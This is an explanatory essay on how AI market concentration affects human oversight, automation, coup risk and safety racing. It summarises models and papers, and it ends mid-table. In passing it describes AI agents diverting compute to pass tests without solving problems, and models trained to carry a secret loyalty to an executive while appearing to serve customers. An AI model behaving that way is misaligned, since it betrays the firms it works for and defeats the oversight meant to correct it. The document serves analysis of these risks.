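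An improvement in what AI produces, by contrast, widens the gap in automation between concentrated and crowded markets. If AI completes more work per task than a person, a firm can win sales from its rivals by automating more. When the rivals do the same, the gains cancel out, but all of them end up with more automation. A monopolist doesn't have this incentive because it has no rivals to win sales from.

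Free entry does not solve the problem, because it spreads the lost sales across more firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found one exception, when integration costs nothing and replacing a worker costs the sector more in sales than it saves the firm. Incumbents may then limit automation and still earn good profits. A newcomer stays out because its entry would lead every firm to automate fully, and it could not then recover its entry costs.

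In this model, a government could also get competing firms to automate at the monopolist's rate by taxing each automated task. The tax would be L(1 − 1/N), the part of the loss that each firm imposes on the others. With five firms the tax is 0.28, and each firm automates (0.7 − 0.28 − 0.07)/1 = 35 percent of its tasks.

The model doesn't distinguish oversight from other tasks. It includes no errors for a reviewer to catch, and a reviewer counts the same as any other worker on the same wage. A monopolist that stopped at 35 percent could still have removed every reviewer it had. It might even remove them first, because a bank can dismiss the person who checks a system and leave the system running, while replacing a loan clerk requires a system that can do the clerk's work.

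### Paying people to stay alert

A firm that keeps its reviewers still has to get them to read carefully, which becomes harder as AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 working paper. When errors are rare, a reviewer who reads carefully almost always finds nothing wrong. The pay needed to keep the reviewer reading therefore rises sharply, according to the school's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

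An employer that can't see how hard a reviewer works might pay a bonus for every file that turns out to be correct. Careful reading catches every error but takes effort that the reviewer values at $10 per file. If the AI is wrong with probability p, a reviewer who signs without reading receives the bonus with probability 1 − p, while a careful one always receives it. Reading therefore raises the expected bonus by p times its size, so the bonus must be at least $10/p to make careful reading worthwhile. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

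If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of files, the necessary pay is $200 per correct file. If it is wrong in one file in a thousand, the necessary pay is $10,000 per correct file, including the 999 in a thousand that the AI got right by itself. Yin and colleagues show that every pay rule based only on accuracy has this problem. A better-designed rule can slow the increase, but the necessary pay still grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero.

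As a remedy, they also propose that the employer plant errors in a few files and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 2 percent of files contain a planted error and the bonus is $500, a careful reviewer earns an average of $10 per file in bonuses, however rare the AI's own mistakes are. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for the fakes.

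A monopolist weighs the same costs and benefits of review as a firm with rivals. It can more easily afford to overpay, but careful reading is just as tedious for its reviewers. The return on review also falls as AI improves. If each error costs the firm $2,000, checking saves $100 per file when the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, but only $2 when it is wrong once in a thousand files. At that rate, a firm that counts only its own losses would find even the $10 review with planted errors too expensive.

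Handing decisions to AI isn't always more profitable, though. Wharton reports that a rational firm may respond to the paradox by dropping oversight and accepting occasional failures, but it may also limit its use of advanced AI or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related 2020 result by Susan Athey and colleagues. Workers who expect an AI to make the decision stop gathering information that the AI lacks. If that information is valuable enough, a firm does better by leaving the decision to people, even when the AI makes better predictions. This gives a firm a reason to keep human authority that doesn't depend on rivals or slack.

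The firm may also keep the oversight job but let the quality of the work decline. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, find that AI can make high effort so expensive to sustain that firms replace well-paid, demanding jobs with badly paid, undemanding ones. Firms may do this even when the better jobs create more total value. A reviewer who signs 400 loan files a day has one of these worse jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which training then reinforces the weakened oversight.

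### One AI controller over many firms

Control of AI systems can also be concentrated while the firms that use them go on competing. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models this case in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In his model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents that can use it for productive work or divert it to something the owners don't want, such as finding a way to pass a test without solving the problem. An agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score on the unwanted task. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely.

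In the basic model, each agent is too small to affect wages or the common risk. Pinter then lets one controller direct the agents of many firms, as an outside AI provider might. The controller also accounts for its effects on both. It has a reason to divert more because productive AI work increases demand for labour, which raises the wages its client firms pay. But diversion also increases the chance of a loss that would hit all its clients, which is a reason to divert less.

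Which effect is larger depends on how dangerous diversion is. Let a be the capacity still doing productive work, out of a total of 1, and let e be the proportional fall in the income firms expect to keep for each unit of capacity diverted. In several of Pinter's numerical examples, a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by 0.4 percent and a 1 percent increase in productive AI work raises it by 0.2 percent. With those values, putting more firms under one controller increases diversion if

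e × a < (0.2 × 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.133,

and reduces it if e × a is larger. Suppose 80 percent of capacity does productive work. If diverting another 1 percent of capacity lowers expected income by 0.1 percent, e × a is 0.08 and a larger controller misuses more capacity. If it lowers expected income by 0.3 percent, e × a is 0.24 and a larger controller misuses less.

The controller in this model is an AI system with its own aims, so the result does not show how a human monopolist would behave. Pinter also lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding, which is closer to human oversight. Each owner takes the common risk as given and ignores the protection its tests give other firms. Even so, owners don't always buy too little verification. When every firm verifies more, productive work expands and wages rise, which makes productive work less profitable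 and partly offsets the gain. Pinter finds a clearer benefit if all firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification at the same time. Under the model's conditions, this reduces diversion and the common risk without reducing useful output.

### Harms that return to the firm

In all these models, a monopolist that cares only about profit takes account only of the harm it would bear itself. Suppose oversight costs C and prevents expected harm of H, a fraction r of which would fall on the firm through lost sales, damages or fines. The firm keeps oversight if rH > C, whereas society as a whole would want it kept if H > C. Market concentration affects the firm's decision when it changes r.

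Concentration raises r when the harm would otherwise fall on rivals. In the layoff model, each of N firms loses only 1/N of the sales that its own automation destroys, while a monopolist loses all of them. Public distrust may work similarly. If an accident at one of five AI developers makes customers avoid the whole industry, the other four share the damage. A sole developer would suffer all of it, so it has more reason to prevent the accident.

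Market concentration does not change the share of harm a developer bears when its product hurts outsiders. Askell and colleagues point out that a biased tool for deciding who stays in jail before trial harms the accused, not the courts that buy it. Suppose human review of such a tool costs $10 million a year and prevents $40 million of harm, of which the developer would have borne $2 million through lawsuits. The developer would lose $8 million by paying for the review, whether it had ten rivals or none.

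Dominance can lower r for harm to customers. A competitive firm loses customers it treats badly, but a monopolist's customers may have nowhere else to go. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan to a creditworthy family may still keep their business if it is the only bank in town.

Askell and colleagues note that a company can't pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than it could pay. In an accident that does $50 billion of damage, a developer worth $1 billion risks at most $1 billion, but one worth $100 billion could have to pay for all of it. A dominant firm therefore has more to lose, as long as a court can establish who was responsible and enforce the judgment.

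Courts and regulators can also raise r directly. Drug companies profit from reaching the market early, yet they generally don't compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of failures. A government can impose such rules on one firm as well as on ten, although it may hesitate to punish a sole supplier that its own hospitals and ministries depend on.

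## The case that concentrated control itself disempowers people

A bank that dismisses its clerks and keeps its reviewers still has human oversight, but the clerks have lost their influence. If one company took over most of a country's office work in this way, millions of people would have no say in what it told its reviewers to allow.

Some critics of concentration accept that a dominant firm or state might keep people in charge of its AI, but question who those people would be. As Chin and colleagues pointed out, control always depends on who has it. Power is concentrated when a small group holds most of the power to decide for everyone. Good human oversight can make this concentration worse, because rulers can use AI against other people only if it reliably does what they want.

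Most people could lose their influence in two ways. Firms and states could hand their decisions to AI systems that nobody really controls, or a few people could make decisions for everyone. A measure against one outcome can bring about the other. For example, if a government put all advanced AI under a nine-member board, it might end the competition that pushes people out of decisions but leave those decisions to the board's nine members.

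### Soldiers, officials and AI workers

Anyone planning a coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part, which is one reason coups are rare in established democracies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They thought this would require AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025.

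Leaders have to earn and keep soldiers' loyalty, but a developer could build an AI system that obeys one person. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robots during a crisis. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders that soldiers might have refused.

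The loyalty could also be secret. If AI systems already did most of a developer's research, its chief executive could tell them to make the next generation of models serve him while appearing to serve customers. That generation would pass the loyalty on to the models it helped build, and some of those might end up controlling military equipment. In both examples the leader can correct or stop the AI at any time, but no soldiers or engineers remain who could refuse to help.

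A single company could run a million or more AI workers. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast that the largest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between 10²³/10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³/10¹³ = 10 billion AI workers. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many as an American employee, so together they could do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and its leaders had to convince them that the work was at least acceptable.

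Davidson and colleagues think this risk is significantly higher with a sole developer but still serious with several companies of similar ability, because any chief executive has great power inside the company. Competition can also add to the risk, since an army that fears falling behind may deploy robots before anyone has tested whose orders they would follow.

Having several suppliers helps more when the army chooses what to buy. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from more than one provider, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. If three companies each supplied a third of the robots, an executive who secretly controlled one third would still face the other two thirds. That might not prevent a coup, because some have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

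### Striking and leaving

Workers can pressure an organisation by stopping work, and customers can do so by taking their business elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes to lose their force once AI can do the work. Hadshar adds that uprisings will lose their force too if AI also does the fighting.

Automation removes workers' power to strike just as completely whether one firm automates everything or three firms do. Three competing firms might automate sooner, since competing firms automated more than a monopolist in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model. A dominant employer might therefore leave its workers with more power to strike, although they would have fewer other places to work.

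The number of rival suppliers directly affects how much a supplier can demand of its customers. Suppose a hospital values an AI service at 90 a month and pays 50 for it. Two rivals offer a similar service at the same price, and switching would cost the hospital the equivalent of 5 a month. The supplier can raise its price or worsen its terms by the equivalent of up to 5 before the hospital leaves. If it were the only supplier, that limit would be 40. The terms might include whether the hospital's doctors can see the evidence behind a recommendation or override it, so a customer with no alternative can lose its own oversight of the AI even while the developer retains plenty.

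An oligopoly of three firms can preserve customers' option to leave, provided the firms offer different things. If none of them lets doctors override the system, switching will not give doctors that ability. American businesses seem to have some choice at present, since Kharazian's payment data imply that many of them pay both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whose preferences count

A firm that competes for customers has to find out what they want. Its sales combine the preferences of millions of people, and it loses money if it gets those preferences wrong. An organisation that could take whatever it needed would have no such reason to consult anyone. It would also have a reason to keep its power even if it believed sharing it would be better, because it could share later but might never get the power back.

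Consumers' influence over firms depends on how much they spend, though. Suppose 1,000 households each spend $30,000 a year, so that firms compete for $30 million. Automation then moves 80 percent of this spending to ten of the households, which own shares in AI companies. Those ten have $2.4 million each to spend, and the other 990 have about $6,000 each. Three developers competing hard for this money would mostly serve the ten. Competition protects ordinary people's influence only while they have money to spend, so wages and redistribution may matter more here than the number of developers.

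Hadshar also worries that concentrated power could narrow the range of values that shape the future. If many people have power, some will probably think hard about what is right, and their disagreements may prompt others to think too. A small group could impose its present views without questioning them. She asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

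People who fear a single dominant AI project have compared it to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even those who mean to use it well. They expect this corruption to have ordinary causes. Most people behave decently partly because others reward decency and punish bad behavior. Someone with enough power no longer depends on those rewards, and subordinates stop bringing them bad news. People willing to behave badly may also be more likely to gain that much power.

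Three projects would keep some of this social pressure. If one of them behaved badly, the other two could punish it. They would also compete to sell their services, which would make outsiders more capable and let those outsiders demand proof that an AI system had no secret loyalties. The three might collude instead, much as Schumpeter's car makers did. A single project could license its model to many companies to adapt and sell. Customers would then have a choice of products, but the project could still cut off any of the companies.

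### Errors that nobody else can catch

Davidson and colleagues give two reasons why a sole developer is more dangerous than several. If its models are far better than anyone else's, no outsider has the expertise to check them for secret loyalties. And if the government and the army rely on it, a single fault or corrupt executive can affect both.

The first reason depends on how far ahead the developer is, as well as how many rivals it has. Suppose a new model has a hidden flaw, and two rival developers examine it independently. If their models are as good as the new one, each rival might have a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5² = 75 percent. If their models are far behind and each rival has only a 5 percent chance, the combined chance falls to 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10 percent, even though there are still three developers.

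A lead of a few months could become much more important. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40 percent chance that, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. Roughly three years separated GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that wrote passable paragraphs, from ChatGPT. At that pace, rivals three or four months behind, as the best open-weight models were in late 2026, might be unable to check the leader's work.

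Rivals also need access to find a secret loyalty in a developer's models. The developer can keep its best models for internal use for months, and auditors may need to see the training data or a model's internal workings. Without a right to inspect, rivals can only test what the developer releases. A government could require inspection of a sole developer too, but it would have to build the expertise itself.

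### Influence over the regulator

Hadshar illustrates the political danger with a fictional company called Apex AI. In 2029, the American government puts all the country's AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president then proposes to block a merger between Apex and a competitor that would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power for American AI. The council's economic models predict a collapse if the merger fails, and the proposal goes no further.

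In this scenario, officials use Apex's systems to judge what is good for the country, so Apex does not need to bribe or threaten anyone. The council's human members have formal authority, but they lack independent information, so their review is nominal. Hadshar also suggests that a company could use AI to lobby each member of Congress with personalised arguments, money and help with re-election. She doesn't know how well this would work, and thinks people may already have fairly good defences against persuasion.

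Voters might not notice that they have lost power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which elections continue and whoever promises the nicest material benefits wins. In that future, people go along with this because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

An oligopoly of three would have some of the same influence. Suppose a safety rule would cost the industry $300 million a year. A sole developer would pay up to $300 million a year to stop it. Each of three equal developers would save only $100 million, and might leave the lobbying to the others. A trade association could solve this problem, so three firms may be nearly as effective as one at fighting a rule that hurts them all.

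Three developers are less likely to agree on a rule that helps one of them at the expense of the other two. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leading project could lobby for restrictions on its competitors, citing national security. If one of the three tried this, the other two would have the money and expertise to explain to officials what was wrong with the proposal. In the Apex scenario, the government had already put the rivals under a council that relied on Apex for information.

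### Whether anybody would be steering

All of these mechanisms leave some people in control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear a future in which nobody is. Davidson (2025) argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of their argument either require misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what people intend, or end with power concentrated among a few people. He thinks all humans could lose power even if developers had solved technical alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

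Davidson objects on economic grounds that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. Most people might still end up poor and powerless, but shareholders would not, and they could have AI systems invest for them.

Davidson's political objection is that very few people would need to cooperate. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and dozens of people control them. If alignment works, those people can ask truthful AI systems whether they are about to lose control, and they have a strong incentive to act on the answer. They also deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish the others for breaking an agreement. He could not see how competition would force them to give up power they wanted to keep.

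Kulveit disagrees about how much the people at the top control now. He argues that prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and that developers will probably align institutional AI with the institution. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Kings once decided what taxes to collect and how to spend them, but now the authority collects them in the king's name and he has little say. A head of government might similarly keep the title while AI systems draft the laws, assess the alternatives and carry out the decision.

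The British monarchy shows that formal authority can outlast real power. But its history looks more like a series of seizures of power than a gradual loss that nobody noticed. The English Parliament's side executed Charles I, James II lost his throne after trying to overrule Parliament, and later kings gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind.

Kulveit also questions whether a government's AI could serve both the state and the people who lead it. If the AI serves the American state as a whole, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, which leads towards no human steering. If it serves the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which leads towards one human steering. Other parts of the state and many citizens would resist that.

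Asking AI for advice may not solve the problem either. An organisation that takes a week to discuss each decision could lose to one whose AI decides in seconds. And if half the leaders let their AI advisers negotiate a treaty on oversight while the other half refuse, the race continues. This objection is weaker when there are only three leaders to persuade.

Davidson tried to build the most convincing scenario in which everyone loses power. Its competitors include about 20 leading AI companies, several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of firms that adapt and sell the models. Firms gain an advantage by using AI systems that spend some resources on worthless aims of their own. People adopt beliefs that justify this, and they buy AI that plays down the long-term danger. Those who object build fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson avoided a version in which a small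 elite takes over first, because he thought it hard to explain how that elite would then lose control.

If Davidson is right, having fewer competitors reduces the risk that no one is in control but increases the risk that a few people make decisions for everyone. A market of three developers would be much closer to the second risk than the first. Davidson also doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might govern better. Whether it did would depend heavily on who chose what it was aligned to.

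### The argument that secure power improves its holder

Concentrated control might give most people good lives even if it takes away their influence. Herd (2026) argues this in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a post on the forum LessWrong about artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people. Herd expects the first ASI systems to follow instructions rather than pursue good values of their own, so a few people could gain enormous power by controlling them.

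Herd argues that most people wish others more good than ill, and that their circumstances shape how they act and, over time, who they become. Past rulers had to worry about rivals who might kill them, and their advisers had reasons to lie. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would be safe and could get honest advice whenever he asked. Generosity would also cost him almost nothing, since the AI could make everyone rich. Herd thinks such a ruler would probably become a better person over decades or centuries of secure reflection.

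Herd estimates a 90 to 99 percent chance of good or very good outcomes if one powerful person gained lasting control, and a 1 to 10 percent chance that this person would be truly horrible, with truly horrible results. He doesn't call this safe, and he would prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better. He also thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one ruler.

These percentages are judgements, and Herd acknowledges that there is little evidence. He observes that powerful people usually care for children and pets and often give to charity. He attributes much of the suffering under dictators to ignorance and bad incentives. In the Soviet region of Ryazan, for instance, a party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev to triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that output fell in later years. Herd also argues that Russian nobles exploited their serfs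 more for money than out of cruelty, but his knowledge of the period comes entirely from asking AI models. No ruler has ever had the kind of security he describes, so there is no direct historical test of his main claim.

The other half of the argument is that spreading this power would be worse. In an earlier essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd compared a world where many people have such AI to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. Each player's AI could design new weapons and better AI. Keeping everyone safe would require either defenses against every kind of attack or constant surveillance of everyone, which would concentrate power again.

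Herd's case against sharing power depends more on whether attack beats defence than on whether secure power improves people. Suppose any person who controls such an AI has a 5 percent chance of being truly horrible. With one controller, the chance of disaster is 5 percent. With three independent controllers, the chance that at least one is horrible is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent. If one attacker can defeat the other two, disaster is nearly three times as likely as with a single controller. If any two can restrain the third, disaster requires at least two horrible controllers, and the chance falls to 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 percent.

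### Objections to trusting a secure ruler

Herd's essay grew out of a written debate with an opponent who expects a world run by one or a few such rulers to go badly. The opponent argues that defences improve along with weapons. Someone might make a virus in a basement, but other people would have AI that could help to find a cure. He also doubts that three or four rival rulers would protect ordinary people, because helping the public uses up resources and the rulers who cared least about the public would tend to win. Herd also expects rivalry to make rulers worse, and both men would rather that nobody built obedient superintelligence at all.

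Herd and his opponent disagree most about what history shows. King Leopold II of Belgium governed the Congo with extreme brutality while treating Belgians well. Herd attributes the brutality to the profits from rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need. His opponent thinks Leopold treated the two populations differently because he had far more power over the Congolese. The opponent adds that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and this did not protect them. Herd replies that the settlers wanted land. The opponent also points out that famines killed many millions of people in India under British rule, but no such famine followed independence.

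A reader of Herd's essay objected that people who harm others for a small gain are the ones to fear, and that taking away the gain doesn't make them good. Herd replied that even the powerful usually have more empathy than sadism, which he thinks is enough for a good future on average when generosity requires no sacrifice. But a ruler might still want things that material wealth can't provide, such as admiration, obedience or everyone's conversion to his religion, and he might prefer flattery to honest advice. Herd thinks a ruler would have to ask a superintelligence for flattery and would remember asking, though he concedes some rulers might do it anyway.

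Hadshar accepts that a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to censor or torture anyone, since dictators repress people partly to stay in power. But spite and fanaticism would remain as motives, and the ruler would still be tempted to set other people's interests aside whenever they became inconvenient, since nobody could do anything about it.

Even a kind ruler would leave everyone else dependent on his continued kindness. Philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. Herd judges a future mainly by how much the people living in it, and thoughtful people today, would approve of it. A comfortable population under one ruler could meet that standard. But someone who values human oversight because it gives people a say in their own lives would consider that future a failure, however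 carefully the ruler supervised his AI.

Hadshar also accepts that a sole developer would not face competitive pressure to neglect safety, but somebody has to become the sole developer first. If the winner will control everything, second place is worth far less than in an ordinary market. Companies and states that expect such a contest may take risks they would otherwise refuse, or try to sabotage one another, while they are still racing.

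## How the number of rivals changes caution in models of an AI race

Developers in a race may all know that haste could cause a catastrophe that ruins them too. Several researchers have built mathematical models of how cautious developers would be in that situation and how their caution depends on the number of developers. In most of these models, a sole developer is the most careful. The models differ on whether a third or fourth rival reduces caution further, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about who can cause the catastrophe and what resources each rival brings.

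### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and m and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If m is large, capability usually decides the race, and reducing safety does little to improve a team's chance of winning.

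A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, all n teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, because they knew their budgets but not how hard AI would be to build.

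If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/m. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The expected gain is therefore d × se/m. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely by d to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is d/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss:

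se/m = 1/n, so s = m/(en).

With n teams, the probability of disaster is 1 − m/(en), or zero if m is at least en. When m and e are both 1, the probability is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. A sole team has no rivals, so it takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

Adding teams increases the danger in this model because a team's own precautions matter only if that team wins. With five teams, a rival wins four times out of five, so a team is less likely to benefit from its own caution, while skipping precautions improves its chances of winning as much as before. Less enmity between teams reduces the danger. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, both teams in a two-team race take full precautions, and the risk in a five-team race falls from 80 to 60 percent.

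### What the teams know about each other

More teams can make the race safer if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Strong teams then expect to win without taking risks, and only teams with a capability below en − e + 1 cut their safety. If m is at least that large, the probability of disaster is

(en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)mⁿ).

With e = 0.5 and m = 5, this gives a 3.0 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. With two teams, a team cuts its safety if its capability is below 1.5. It then wins only if its rival is also below 1.5, so the chance of a risky winner is (1.5/5)² = 9 percent. Such a winner causes a disaster a third of the time on average. With five teams, the threshold rises to 3, but all five fall below it only (3/5)⁵ ≈ 7.8 percent of the time. When they do, the best of the five is likely to be close to the threshold, so its average risk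 is one sixth.

When every team knows every team's capability, the front-runner's safety depends on its lead, G. If the front-runner wins with safety s, the runner-up's expected payoff is s(1 − e). To win instead, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − G, and its expected payoff would also be s − G. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s − G ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ G/e. The front-runner can therefore set its safety at G/e, or at 1 if G is larger than e.

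The table gives the probability of disaster in all three situations when e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | m = 1, two teams | m = 1, five teams | m = 5, two teams | m = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

With full information, a front-runner whose lead is 0.5 takes full precautions whether it has one rival or four. More teams raise the risk only because they tend to narrow the lead. With m = 5, the lead is below 0.5 in 19 percent of races between two teams and in 41 percent of races among five. One strong developer with four weak rivals would therefore be more careful than either of two equally matched developers. The full-information version probably fits AI developers best, because they can follow each other's progress through public releases and tests. It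 suggests that a developer's lead predicts its caution better than its market share does.

### When any player can cause the catastrophe

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), any player can cause one. Each of N players decides how tightly to restrict its technology, which for AI includes how much the system may do independently. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but they trigger a catastrophe if they pass a threshold that nobody knows in advance. If even one player crosses the threshold, every player loses 1. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize worth v, and looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning it.

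In this model, two competitors are the worst case. When all N players are equally loose, a player that loosens its restrictions by 1 percent raises its chance of winning by a(N − 1)/N² percentage points, where a measures how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. The fraction (N − 1)/N² is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, so each player gains less from loosening as the number of players grows. Polborn writes that "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die," so the harm to that player barely changes.

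Polborn works through an example in which the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen. With v = 0.1 and a = 30, his formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe for two players, 39 for three, 32 for five and 21 for ten. If the contest is less decisive, with a = 3, the chance is 6.7 percent for two players and 4.5 percent for five. A single developer would gain nothing from taking any risk. These figures are for the safest outcome that rivals can sustain. The players can also get stuck with no restrictions, because a player who is cautious while the others are reckless only lowers its own chance of winning.

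In this example, the prize is a tenth as large as each player's loss from a catastrophe, yet two rivals accept a 42 percent risk. This is a problem for Millidge's view that an oligopoly can pay for safety. Going from ten developers to two would double the risk, and only going from two to one would remove it.

Polborn's result applies when v is no more than 1 and a new player is no more reckless than the others. All players end up equally careless, and how careless they are depends only on the player who values the prize most. An eleventh developer that cared far more about winning than the first ten could make all of them less careful.

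### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

A later paper that Polborn co-wrote, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), suggests the opposite. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

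Having more firms makes this race faster and more dangerous. The comparison holds the industry's total resources fixed, as if a company with 10,000 engineers split into five companies with 2,000 each. Together, the five assign more engineers to speed and fewer to safety than the single company did. Polborn's earlier model has no fixed total of resources to divide, since players can loosen their restrictions without using any.

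Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the race is so dangerous that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda, quoted by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

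In a made-up example, the winner gains 60 from AGI and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. With few firms, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, so the expected value of winning is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 28. With many firms, the chance rises to 50 percent, and the expected value of winning falls to 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20. But a firm that lets a rival win can expect −0.5 × 100 = −50, so it is still 30 better off winning.

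Making the catastrophe worse doesn't change this. If the harm to each firm is 200 instead of 100, winning is worth −70 and losing −100, and the difference is still 30. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of when to deploy AGI. The catastrophe lowers every player's payoff no matter who deploys first, so it cancels out of the decision and its size doesn't deter anyone. This depends on the danger being much the same whoever wins. A firm that believed its own haste was the main danger would have a reason to slow down.

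Extra money always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, it can make AGI safer because developers spend some of it on safety, while with many firms it makes AGI more dangerous. This gives the argument from slack some formal support. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A government project that put safety first could also lead private firms to be more careful.

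### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar race, from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers uses a fixed 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, chooses what share to use for making models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. A slower developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's future profits.

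How fast developers go depends on what they would accept in return for delaying another month. Let V be the percentage by which everyone's chance of survival rises if all developers take a month longer. With N developers, one that delays alone raises that chance by only V/N, because it produces one Nth of the danger. The part of the danger from its speed that falls on the other developers is called the hazard externality.

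Delay has two costs for the developer. It receives its profits a month later, which lowers their value by the monthly discount rate r. It also becomes less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership. Let k be the percentage by which a month's head start improves a developer's odds against a rival. When all N developers are level, a month's delay reduces a developer's chance of winning by a proportion k(N − 1)/N. If the prize makes up a share p of what the developer expects to earn, the delay costs it k(N − 1)p/N of its expected earnings. It therefore accepts the month if

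V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)p/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that V has to reach:

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p.

A common rule is a limit that binds all competitors equally. If it delays everyone by a month, nobody falls behind and the whole of V counts, so the developers as a group accept the delay if V is at least r. Gan's model assumes at least two developers, but setting N = 1 in the formula gives the same threshold, r. On this reasoning, even a monopolist that cared only about its profits would go as slowly as an industry under the best common rule.

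In Gan's main example, r is 0.25 percent and k is 7.5 percent. A year's head start then multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The prize is worth three times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, so p = 3/(3 + N).

| Developers | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
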